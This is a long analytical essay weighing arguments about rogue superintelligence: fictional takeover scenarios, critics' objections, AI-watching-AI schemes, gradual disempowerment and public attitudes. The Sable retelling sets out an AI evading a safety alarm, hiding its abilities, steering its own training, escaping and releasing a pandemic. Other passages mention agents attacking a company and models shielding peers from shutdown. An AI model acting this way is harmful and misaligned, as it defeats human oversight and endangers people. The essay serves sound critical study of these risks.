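The analogy is weaker than it looks, because we know what Deep Blue is trying to do. As a reader commented on *Belief in Intelligence*, you can't predict the result without knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. No rule defines a superintelligence's goal the way the rules of chess define winning, and that goal is what the two sides disagree about. The chess argument shows that a superintelligence would probably get what it wanted, but not that it would want anything harmful to people.

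Both players in chess also start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who started with only a king and two pawns would lose to a competent amateur, and a new AI system might start with little more than access to its company's computers. People who bet on Kasparov have also seen his record, whereas no superintelligence has one.

Finally, chess is a closed game. As Yudkowsky points out, a beginner can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that it won't upset the board. The real world offers many more options, so a superintelligence would be harder to predict there, though it would also find the world harder to predict. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty grows quickly as forecasts extend further ahead. Even a superhuman planner could fail if its plan relied on how millions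 of people would react over several months.

### Three scenarios

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* in 2022. He wanted to show a sudden catastrophe that required no new scientific discovery, so he used known kinds of neural network and linked the plot to research papers. A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an automated search for better learning programs, which produces a far more capable system than anyone expected. The system has read a great deal of the internet, including discussions of the paperclip maximiser. It considers whether it might be one and works out that acting like one could earn it an enormous reward. It then escapes from the company's computers and copies itself, and people respond too slowly to save themselves. They could easily have stopped it while it was a single experiment on the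 company's machines, but nobody was watching for that kind of danger.

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, is much slower and more political. Its main premises are that AI systems will speed up AI research and that the United States and China will each fear falling behind. A company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help build the next. China steals one of them, which makes the Americans more reluctant to pause. Later in 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their latest model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and intends to make its successor serve Agent-4's goals.

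A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If the committee carries on, Agent-4's successors gain people's trust and eventually wipe them out. If it slows down, the company shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power. Unlike in Gwern's story, people's best chance to stop the AI comes late, and they know they have it.

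The Sable story takes up the middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A company called Galvanic has a new model, Sable, which it sets to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. The main events are as follows:

1. Sable runs on 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. It mostly thinks in long lists of numbers that people cannot read.
2. It works out new ways of thinking. Galvanic's safety measures had worked on earlier models, but one that should raise the alarm fails, because Sable's thoughts are no longer in the form it was designed to catch.
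3. Sable hides what it can do. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but that would attract attention.
4. It words its thoughts so that the next day's training will strengthen the tendencies it wants to keep.
5. It gets out of Galvanic's control, and it also tampers with a smaller model that Galvanic is making from it.
6. It causes a pandemic with a disease of its own design. According to Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, AI researchers are among the first targets.

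Galvanic could have prevented all this by not starting the sixteen-hour run, or perhaps by stopping Sable the next morning if the alarm had worked. After that, nobody knows that Sable needs to be stopped.

Yudkowsky and Soares deal with Campbell's objection partly by giving Sable more time. They calculate that it has over a trillion thoughts during the night, and that a person thinking at 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need fourteen thousand years to have as many, even if each of Sable's thoughts were worth only one word. Vinge called this weak superhumanity, meaning a mind that is mainly faster than a human one. Readers can imagine what a determined person might achieve in fourteen thousand years, but not the new ways of thinking in step 2, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't describe in detail.

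### What happens when the details change

In a video for a general audience, the channel AI in Context retold the story with a different Sable. Its list of changes, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that some were only to save time. The pandemic in the book comes in several waves, for example, and the video had to fit the story and the book's main arguments into 40 minutes. Other changes made Sable more like a scaled-up version of current language models:

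| | The book | The video |
|---|---|---|
| How Sable reasons | In lists of numbers | In tokens, the pieces of text that current models use |
| How it uses many processors | As one mind with shared memories | As many separate copies |
| How it changes itself | By influencing the training Galvanic gives it | By retraining itself directly |

AI in Context says it wanted to show that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough, without any major breakthrough in design. It says it was not criticising the book's realism.

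The changes help the argument by showing that the disaster doesn't depend on those features of the original Sable. But a model that reasons in words leaves a record its developers can read, so the plot needs another reason for them to miss the plan. They might not check the record, or it might not reflect everything the model is doing. Both explanations are believable, but either one adds an assumption.

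### Why detail persuades

When Yudkowsky tells people that he works on advanced AI, they often mention the *Terminator* films or *The Matrix*. In an October 2007 essay, he called this the logical fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* reproduces a summary of the essay. The fallacy is to draw conclusions about the real world from things that a writer invented and selected for a story. Someone who estimated the murder rate in English villages from detective novels would get a figure that was far too high, however many novels they read.

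This warning applies to Sable as much as to Skynet. A story can still explain what a claim means, or show that events people considered impossible are consistent with one another. It misleads when readers remember it as something that happened. Ball notes that in the parables that open the book's chapters, sceptics scoff at a wiser, more worried character and soon die horribly. Yudkowsky and Soares decided who would die, so these deaths are not evidence against real sceptics.

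Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely when it should make it seem less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this with professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

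Adding steps to a story makes it less likely to come true. If a disaster requires ten things to happen, and each has a 90 per cent chance once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent. A reader who finds every step very believable will probably find the whole story believable too, even though it will probably not happen.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours lists real research next to elements of the plot on the web page for its video *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, such as models that resist shutdown or notice that they are being tested. This makes the individual steps more believable. But researchers observed these behaviours in different models and experiments, while the story depends on one system combining them and succeeding every time.

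Multiplying can also make an outcome look too unlikely, because later steps may be almost certain once the early ones have happened. If the first three steps each had a 90 per cent chance and the other seven each had 99 per cent, the chance of all ten happening would be about 68 per cent. A critic can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and doubting each one slightly.

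### Many routes to one ending

People who defend scenarios have a better reply, which is that the particular story doesn't need to come true. If a superintelligence could defeat humanity in many ways, the story describes only one of them. A critic could be right that each story is improbable and still be wrong to feel safe. Suppose there are twenty independent routes to disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 64 per cent.

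This result depends heavily on the routes being independent. They might instead all require the machine to get past its developers' monitoring first. If it has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, and each route then has a 50 per cent chance of working, each route still has a 5 per cent chance overall. But the chance of disaster is now just under 10 per cent, because the monitoring usually blocks all twenty routes at once.

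Sable's story has both structures. Sable must first become much more capable than Galvanic expects, escape the alarm, hide its abilities and get out, and failure at any of these steps could end the story. Once it is free and has plenty of resources, the disease is only one of its options, so removing the disease from the plot wouldn't save anyone. If, for illustration, Sable had a 35 per cent chance of getting that far and a 64 per cent chance of then causing disaster, the overall chance of disaster would be only about 22 per cent, because its many ways to attack don't make up for having few ways to escape.

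Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI also has many ways to escape. If Galvanic's alarm works, another company may train a similar system the next year with a worse alarm. The video partly supports this, since it replaced several early details and kept the ending. But companies learn from each other's accidents and often use similar safeguards, so their chances of failure are not independent. Similar safeguards could protect all of them or expose them all to the same weakness.

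Gwern's story is structured much like Sable's, with a narrow beginning and many possibilities after the escape. Its beginning is even narrower in one respect, because the machine gets its goal from peculiar reasoning about whether it is a paperclip maximiser. But a different odd goal might have led to the same ending, because some instrumental goals are useful to almost any agent.

Most of the dates and political events in *AI 2027* could change without affecting the danger, though they make it look like the longest chain of events of the three. If China never stole a model, for example, OpenBrain might still hurry because of American competitors. But the committee's decision determines whether humanity survives, so the authors clearly don't think every route leads to disaster.

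### Can anything count against such a story?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares use fiction to make up for a lack of evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they open by acknowledging that critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in the outcome, but their argument doesn't depend on who they are.

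They ask for a theory whose predictions about weaker systems people could check now, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. They found that the chapter meant to explain why AI would have alien goals contains a conversation between two aliens and a series of sketches about an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real models. They compare the book to theology because it reasons at length about an extremely powerful being that nobody has observed and ends in either salvation or extinction.

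In their book's online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list real cases that they consider examples of alien drives, including a model that cheated on programming tasks, ChatGPT's period of excessive flattery, and Grok, a chatbot that made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that people also cheat, flatter and hold antisemitic views, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives better. Their reply seems correct but not very reassuring, since people have done terrible things when they had enough power.

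The two sides disagree more sharply about what an AI's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because its developers trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office. They say the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

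The comparison leaves out how much we know about colleagues. People have shared food for thousands of years, and poisoners are rare. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent machines, or a good estimate of how many would behave well only while they were weak. But Barnett et al. are right that someone who discounts good behaviour should be able to say what would change their mind. One possible answer is evidence from the kind of search that uncovered the hidden objective in Anthropic's audit. If such methods kept finding goals that researchers had planted, but found nothing worrying in ordinary models of increasing ability, the theory of hidden alien goals would become less plausible.

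Barnett and colleagues also wrote that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. That was still true after OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. The attack made some steps in these stories more believable, but it is less useful for deciding between the two theories. Barnett and colleagues had already accepted that AI systems might exploit flaws in how people score them, and a group of agents could do serious damage for that reason without any plan against humanity.

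*AI 2027* shows that a scenario can make predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. In February 2026, its authors graded its forecasts for 2025 and estimated that the developments they could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of events in the story would take about eighteen months in reality. This was a fair test of the forecasts about AI progress, but it couldn't test whether a future Agent-4 would deceive its makers or what a committee would do about it, and the ending depends mostly on those.

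### One attempt or many

Collier, who is worried about superintelligence herself, finds a different gap in the book. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, she argues that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a sudden jump from AI below the human level to AI far above it, but give this idea two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. Their claim that humanity will get only one attempt at making a superintelligence safe is easiest to believe if the last system before the jump has almost nothing in common with the first one after it.

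Collier writes that AI progress has been fast but fairly predictable. Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years in that range. She notes that even *AI 2027* predicts that several competing systems will become more capable over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them misbehaving.

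Yudkowsky responded to an earlier version of the review by saying that his arguments don't depend on a fast jump. Collier disagreed, because she thinks that without one it is very hard to believe either that disaster is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail.

The book describes the problem as a gap between "before", when a machine is too weak to kill everyone, and "after", when a superintelligence that tried to would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas and survive their mistakes before the gap, but those ideas must already work after it. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the line is so sharp. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which couldn't take over the world either. They argue that AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage, in which developers can find and correct faults, as they did when they made language models more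 obedient from one version to the next.

In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a comparison to dragons. If people tried to enslave hostile young dragons, it wouldn't matter how quickly the dragons grew up, because the adults would eventually roast everyone. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether a slower childhood would make them safer. The comparison also assumes that the dragons would stay hostile whatever their keepers did, but the dispute is about whether developers can make an AI less hostile.

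Yudkowsky reasonably argues that slow progress doesn't remove the danger. However gradually AI improves, there could be a first system able to defeat humanity, and a treacherous turn would still be possible. But slow progress would give developers years to study systems almost as capable as that one. To show that developers must fail, as their book's title implies, Yudkowsky and Soares would need to explain why nothing learned from those systems would help with the next one.

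## The view that the machine is the wrong antagonist

Some writers think that people who fear a rogue superintelligence are worried about the wrong danger. They make four claims: that the villain is a portrait of the people who fear it, that companies already behave like runaway machines, that many AIs would keep one another in check, and that AI will spread slowly and remain a tool. Each claim contradicts a different step in the argument for danger, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

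### A portrait of its makers

In 2017, Elon Musk gave the example of an AI tasked with picking strawberries that keeps improving itself and ends up destroying civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang replies in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that every technology start-up would like to behave this way, growing exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. He thinks the idea of superintelligence is so vague that people could just as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems nobody else understands. In his view, technologists imagine limitless expansion because they can't conceive of moderation as a virtue. He made the point more broadly in a 2021 interview, quoted in The New York Times' *The Imminent Danger of A.I. Is One We're Not Talking About*: "most fears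 about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism."

Chiang thinks the fears of superintelligence are genuine but don't reflect a real threat. He rejects the idea that companies might be using these fears to distract from their own conduct, because Mark Zuckerberg, who had as much to hide as anyone, was complacent about AI.

Explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) compares Chiang's reasoning to arguing that, because stars resemble fusion power plants, nobody will ever build a fusion power plant. The explanation also fits the history badly, since Butler published his letter in New Zealand in 1863 and the machinery in Wiener's example bankrupts a capitalist.

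Chiang's other argument does deny the premise that a machine could be superintelligent and still pursue one goal without limit. Nearly every adult has at some time stepped back and asked whether what they were doing was a good idea, an ability Chiang calls "insight". He used to find it odd that machines supposedly able to solve problems no human could would lack insight, until he realised that companies lack it too. He still writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own interests or anyone else's. Müller and Cannon later made a similar argument about their Go program, and Häggström's reply to them applies here too. The machine could step back, but it would judge the plan by how many strawberries it produced. The plan would be bad for people, but whether it would be bad for the machine depends on its goals.

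His examples of companies even support the opposing view. Uber, he writes, persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He presumes that the people who run companies are capable of insight, but thinks the market doesn't reward them for using it. If so, an organisation full of intelligent people can pursue growth without restraint, which makes it harder to believe that intelligence alone would restrain a machine.

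Chiang is more persuasive about priorities. In 2017, the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was already doing harm, while superintelligence was hypothetical. But people can worry about both, and the two worries now overlap more, because Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, build advanced AI.

### Companies as slow machines

Another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, took the comparison literally in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave at a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He says that artificial intelligence arrived between 1553 and 1844, as the "very old, very slow" AIs that people call corporations. (In 1844 the British government began letting anyone register a company for a fee.) Boing Boing (2017) groups him with Chiang because both think technology billionaires fear the businesses they supposedly command and are projecting that fear onto computers.

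Stross argues that besides their overt goals, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, all companies share a hidden goal of bringing in revenue, because companies without revenue go bust or are absorbed by bigger rivals. A company can replace any employee, including the chief executive. It usually earns money by pursuing its overt goal, but it may instead change its surroundings so that money comes in anyway. Car makers, for example, lobbied for laws that favoured cars over buses and trams. Stross counts car makers, oil companies, road builders and accident insurers as one system, which kills about one and a quarter million people a year.

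Companies' shared need for revenue resembles instrumental convergence, but companies don't have to work out that revenue is useful, because those that neglect it disappear. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

Stross denies that anyone is about to build the kind of agent the threat argument requires. He sees little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI is coming soon, or that many people want it, since a machine with a human mind would be as prone to idleness as a person. He expects self-optimising tools that are no more like a human mind than a Boeing 737 is like a seagull. But a machine can be dangerous without resembling a person, as the paperclip maximiser would be. Developers have also found many customers for agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

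The comparison with companies fails partly because a company can act only through people, whereas software doesn't need their cooperation. If a chemical firm's managers decided to dump waste in a river, somebody would have to drive the lorry, and could refuse or call a newspaper. Employees often go along with harmful orders, but few would knowingly help to kill everyone, including their own children. This protection may weaken because, as Stross points out, companies keep a human worker only while software can't do the job more efficiently.

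Governments can also fine a company, break it up or imprison its directors. Regulation is often poor, and Stross describes how companies influence the laws that are supposed to control them. But a company has offices and bank accounts, and it can't copy itself onto computers in fifty countries overnight.

A company also isn't cleverer than everyone outside it. It can do far more work than one person, but adding people doesn't produce a much better mind. In 1999, Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move over the internet. Journalists, rivals and regulators can often work out what a company is doing because they are about as clever as its staff.

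The analogy shows that an artificial system of roughly human ability can have a legitimate purpose and no malice, yet do great harm that is hard to correct. A superintelligence could still be worse, because it would be harder to stop.

William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984) includes both companies and AIs as agents. Its hacker hero, Case, thinks of multinational companies as almost immortal organisms, because others replace any executives who are killed. An AI called Wintermute, which belongs to a rich family's business, secretly recruits him to remove the restrictions that stop it from merging with another AI. Special police exist to prevent AIs from becoming too intelligent, and Wintermute kills the officers who arrest Case. Yet it is hardly the villain, since the family is decadent and murderous, and one of the family's founders gave Wintermute its wish to merge. After the merger,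 the new mind looks for others of its own kind, and Case finds another job. The machine escapes with a goal of its own, but its escape doesn't harm humanity. Gibson doesn't explain why it has no use for the energy and matter that people depend on.

### Machines that watch one another

The novelist David Brin thinks people imagine the wrong number of machines. Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, complains that almost every expert pictures AI as a corporate slave, an ever-expanding blob or a single Skynet. In his essay for the magazine Wired, WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he compares these to feudalism, chaos and despotism. He would prefer many separate AIs of roughly equal strength, which would hold one another accountable as rival lawyers do. The scheme works like this:

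1. Every AI above a certain level of ability keeps a "Soul Kernel" in one particular piece of computer memory. It can work anywhere, but the kernel identifies it, much as a driving licence identifies a driver.
2. People and other AIs can check the kernel, and refuse to do business with any AI that doesn't have one.
3. An AI that exposes another's bad behaviour earns a reward, such as more memory or processing power.
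4. An AI that loses its kernel, for example after a legal case, has to find another trusted host, offer an improved version of itself or become an outlaw.

Brin argues that a superintelligence would face other machines as well as people. Human regulators can't keep up with very fast machines, he says, but other machines can, and they would continue to as all of them became cleverer. Brin (2026), in *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, prefers this rivalry to kill switches or to teaching machines ethics. He doubts that teaching them ethics would work because their training data contains so many counterexamples. He earlier told Gizmodo Australia that the real villain in Michael Crichton's techno-thrillers is secrecy, because the disasters happen when scientists avoid criticism.

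Having several AIs watch another could help a great deal if they don't all miss the same things. Suppose nine AIs watch a tenth, and each has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that it is cheating. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice about 96 per cent of the time. If similar training has given them the same blind spot, so that either all nine notice the cheating or none do, the chance is still 30 per cent.

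The watchers might also take the cheat's side. In 2026, OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another through unapproved channels, and the University of California researchers found models protecting other models from shutdown. Brin could fairly reply that nobody had set those systems up as rivals or rewarded them for informing. But even real rivals, such as two supermarkets that report each other's false advertising, won't report a way of underpaying farmers that benefits them both. AIs might similarly protect one another's property but not people's. Brin wants people to keep influencing what counts as bad behaviour, but he doesn't explain how they would enforce their view if all the machines disagreed.

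The scheme also depends on the AIs being about equally strong, whereas Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might well have no rival. Brin's assumption is more plausible if AI improves gradually and several companies stay close in capability, as they have so far. Brin claims that nothing else can work, but he doesn't claim to know that his scheme will.

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, many superintelligences called Minds run a society's spaceships and artificial worlds, while its human citizens live in comfort and do as they like. In *Excession* (1996), one ship reads people's thoughts without permission, and the other Minds shun it and give it an obscene nickname. Brin hopes for this sort of mutual discipline. But in the same book, a group of Minds secretly provokes a war with a cruel alien species they want to reform, and other Minds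 suspect a plot but fail to prevent it.

People are safe in the Culture mainly because most Minds are fond of them, and people couldn't switch the Minds off if that changed. Banks therefore accepts that people would lose control of superintelligent machines, but rejects the premise that the machines' goals would be bad for people. The novels make a future under benevolent machines easy to imagine and even attractive, but they don't explain how anyone could bring it about.

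### A tool that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that people who talk about superintelligence misunderstand how technology changes the world. They set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

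Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Each stage takes time, however fast the one before it. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

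Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, but they mainly dispute the premise that a very intelligent machine would quickly become powerful. They restated their view in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by redesigning itself. For the same reason, they don't think an AI that repeatedly improved itself would become a superintelligence. They also think people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard.

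*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor felt that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had mostly talked past them in an earlier reply.

Slow adoption is a weaker safeguard against a rogue machine than against sudden unemployment. A hospital that is cautious about adopting AI protects its patients from a bad product, but its caution doesn't stop an AI from breaking into its computers. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a security test, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when someone deploys AI, not when a company develops it. The incident also partly supports them, because people outside the system could still contain it. Their argument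 is weaker against a machine that needs only a network connection to gain power than against one that needs new factories or years of experiments.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change even if AI's abilities keep improving rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. That makes the view hard to test, and critics make the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. But Narayanan and Kapoor do predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and either prediction could fail. They also plan to turn their tests of AI agents into an early warning system. They admit that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale".

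### Losing control without a villain

AI might spread slowly and still eventually replace people in most of their work. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's view may allow for this over several decades, and argues that "normal" would then be the wrong word.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues consider a slow change of this kind dangerous in itself. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that people could lose control of their future without any machine plotting against them:

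1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Employers needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, and competition pushes organisations to use it.
3. As these institutions need people less, they have less reason to look after them. People also lose ways to object, since a strike achieves nothing if machines do the work.
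4. The losses reinforce one another. Businesses that earn most of the money can influence the laws, for example, and the laws may then favour further automation.

An economy could keep growing while a shrinking share of it served people. Eventually, people might be unable to regain their influence or even get what they need to live. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a partial parallel, because they depend less on taxes and often give their citizens less say.

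This argument requires neither a treacherous turn nor a superintelligence. It could hold even if every AI did what its user asked. It is closest to Stross's argument, with companies that gradually lose their human parts, but unlike Stross it takes very capable AI seriously. It also reverses Butler's reason for optimism, that machines would need people.

People might see the problem coming and stop it, perhaps with advice from the same obedient machines. They could tax automated businesses and share the proceeds, as some oil-producing states do. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that each company and country would lose by holding back alone, even if all would be better off holding back together. But governments have sometimes overcome that difficulty, as when they agreed to stop producing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The pressure to compete is real, but it doesn't follow that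 people would fail to resist it.

Novelists have written less about this danger, perhaps because it has no antagonist. Chiang has said stories about systems and bureaucracies crushing people are harder to tell and less visceral.

### Where the disagreements begin

In the early 2010s, the website SF Signal asked a panel of science fiction writers whether AI threatened humanity, after *Aeon* magazine published an article warning that it might. The website io9 republished some of their answers. Gizmodo's *Science fiction authors decide* names eleven of the writers, quotes seven and reports that most of the responses were critical of the warning or even a bit dismissive.

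Wesley Chu mocked the record of futurists, who had promised every family a flying car. Karl Schroeder thought the real invention would be "Artificial Desire", and called an AI that pursued its own interests "a completely avoidable design failure". The coin experiment suggests that such failures are harder to avoid than he assumed. Neal Asher asked how an AI could change the world if it couldn't pick up a screwdriver, and told readers to ask Stephen Hawking. Hawking is an odd example, because he couldn't pick up a screwdriver but had great influence by communicating with people who could.

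Others were less dismissive. Guy Haley worried about unthinking machines that nobody could stop, like the brooms in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". James K. Decker imagined a machine that maximised human happiness by immobilising everyone and wiring up their pleasure centres. James Lovegrove foresaw churches that worshipped an unknowable AI, and Gregg Rosenblum expected a mixture of good and bad. Seven short answers are too few to show what novelists in general think, but they show that some people write about robots for a living without fearing them.

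Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Why They Disagree*, which first appeared in December 2025. They used language models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models separately identified each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and another model combined the results. This produced 1,943 conclusions. Of the 209 about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

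The researchers then paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. They had the models judge whether the two conclusions contradicted each other and, if so, which premises were responsible. Of 9,182 pairs, 7,526 conflicted. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they counted every disagreement, but the table covers only the "root" ones, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. If these had been spread evenly over the premises, the two columns below would match:

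| Type of premise | Average share of premises | Average share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The optimists and pessimists therefore disagreed mainly about what will happen and why. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of good AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure. On AI companionship, values and definitions seemed to matter more, but that sample was too small to be sure.

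Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models probably summarised the guests fairly. The reviewers didn't check the later step, which identified where two arguments diverge. The guests of a single technology podcast are also an unusual group and may share more values than the public does. Chiang's complaint that people worry about imaginary machines instead of real companies is partly about what deserves attention, and a comparison of optimists with pessimists could easily miss it.

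## What stories of rogue AI do to readers and to AI systems

Researchers often complain that films have given the public the wrong idea of superintelligence. Some now suspect that stories of rogue AI also affect AI systems, which learn from enormous amounts of text, including science fiction. An effect on AI systems would be easier to test than an effect on people, because researchers can train two copies of a model on different texts and compare them, which they can't do with a person.

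### What the public believes

Between May 2017 and May 2018, the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and a research centre at the University of Cambridge brought together more than 150 experts for four workshops on stories about AI. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) presents the experts' view that stories in the English-speaking West tend towards extreme hopes or extreme fears, and usually give the machine a human body. British news media often illustrate articles about AI safety with the Terminator. In Japan, the most familiar intelligent machine is Doraemon, a plump, friendly robot cat.

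The experts thought that such stories affect people and policy. Exaggerated fears might lead governments to regulate too heavily, or distract them from present problems such as biased decisions by algorithms. But some participants thought that fear of nuclear power had been partly useful, because it encouraged people in the industry to take safety seriously. Several speakers had been prominent in earlier public arguments about nuclear power, genetically modified crops or climate change, so their opinions deserve some weight. But the workshops did not measure any story's effect on its audience, and the Royal Society recommended a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers.

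For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) surveyed 1,078 people online and weighted the answers to represent the UK population. Those who had heard of AI considered eight statements about what it might do, four hopeful and four fearful. The statement closest to a story of rogue AI was that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than people. Of the respondents, 44 per cent had come across this idea, 45 per cent were concerned about it, and 30 per cent thought it likely to come true. More (51 per cent) were concerned that people would rely too much on machines, which would replace them in jobs and relationships.

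These figures show that the idea is common but not that fiction spread it. Respondents said whether they had heard each idea in the media or in conversation, so a film counted the same as a news report or a chat at work. The statement is also milder than the plot of a *Terminator* film, and someone who agreed with it might have been thinking of automated share trading. When respondents described AI in their own words, a quarter of the answers mentioned robots. Films could explain this, but so could the overlap between robotics and AI. Only 14 people mentioned fiction, which Cave and colleagues consider too few to support a conclusion.

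Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. More men than women had heard that computers might become more powerful than people (48 per cent against 39). Cave and colleagues suggest this may be because publishers and film-makers long aimed science fiction at teenage boys. They were surprised that people with less education and lower incomes were less familiar with the idea, since tabloid newspapers so often print pictures of the Terminator. Those pictures may not be enough to convey the idea to readers.

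If a survey found that people who had seen *The Terminator* worried more about AI, the film might have worried them, or worried people might be more likely to choose that sort of film. People who follow technology closely might also watch more science fiction and know more about real risks. A good comparison group would be hard to find because so many people have seen these films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several films about AI. People who have seen none of them probably differ from everyone else in other ways, such as age or interest in technology.

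An experiment can deal with this problem by asking people for their views before and after they read something. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes one with five sets of reading material. Four cover either language models or recommendation systems, in language that either does or doesn't make the system sound like a person. The fifth, called "Doomsday", consists of articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI. This design can show how alarming articles affect readers' opinions, but a film might work differently because its audience knows the events are invented and may care much more about the characters than about anyone in an article.

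To test whether fiction changes how people feel about AI, researchers could randomly assign people to watch either a film about a rogue AI or an unrelated thriller, then question both groups again a month later. If only the first group became more worried about AI, the film would be the likely cause. That wouldn't show that the film had misled them, because stories can also lead people to true beliefs.

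### How a story could affect a language model

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that models trained on text about misbehaving AI become more likely to misbehave. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorem about staying switched on, wrote in March 2025 that such text might be "poisoning" AI models. The suggested mechanism is as follows:

1. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of an enormous amount of text. This text includes novels about rogue machines, news reports about AI, and researchers' own papers on how an AI might deceive people.
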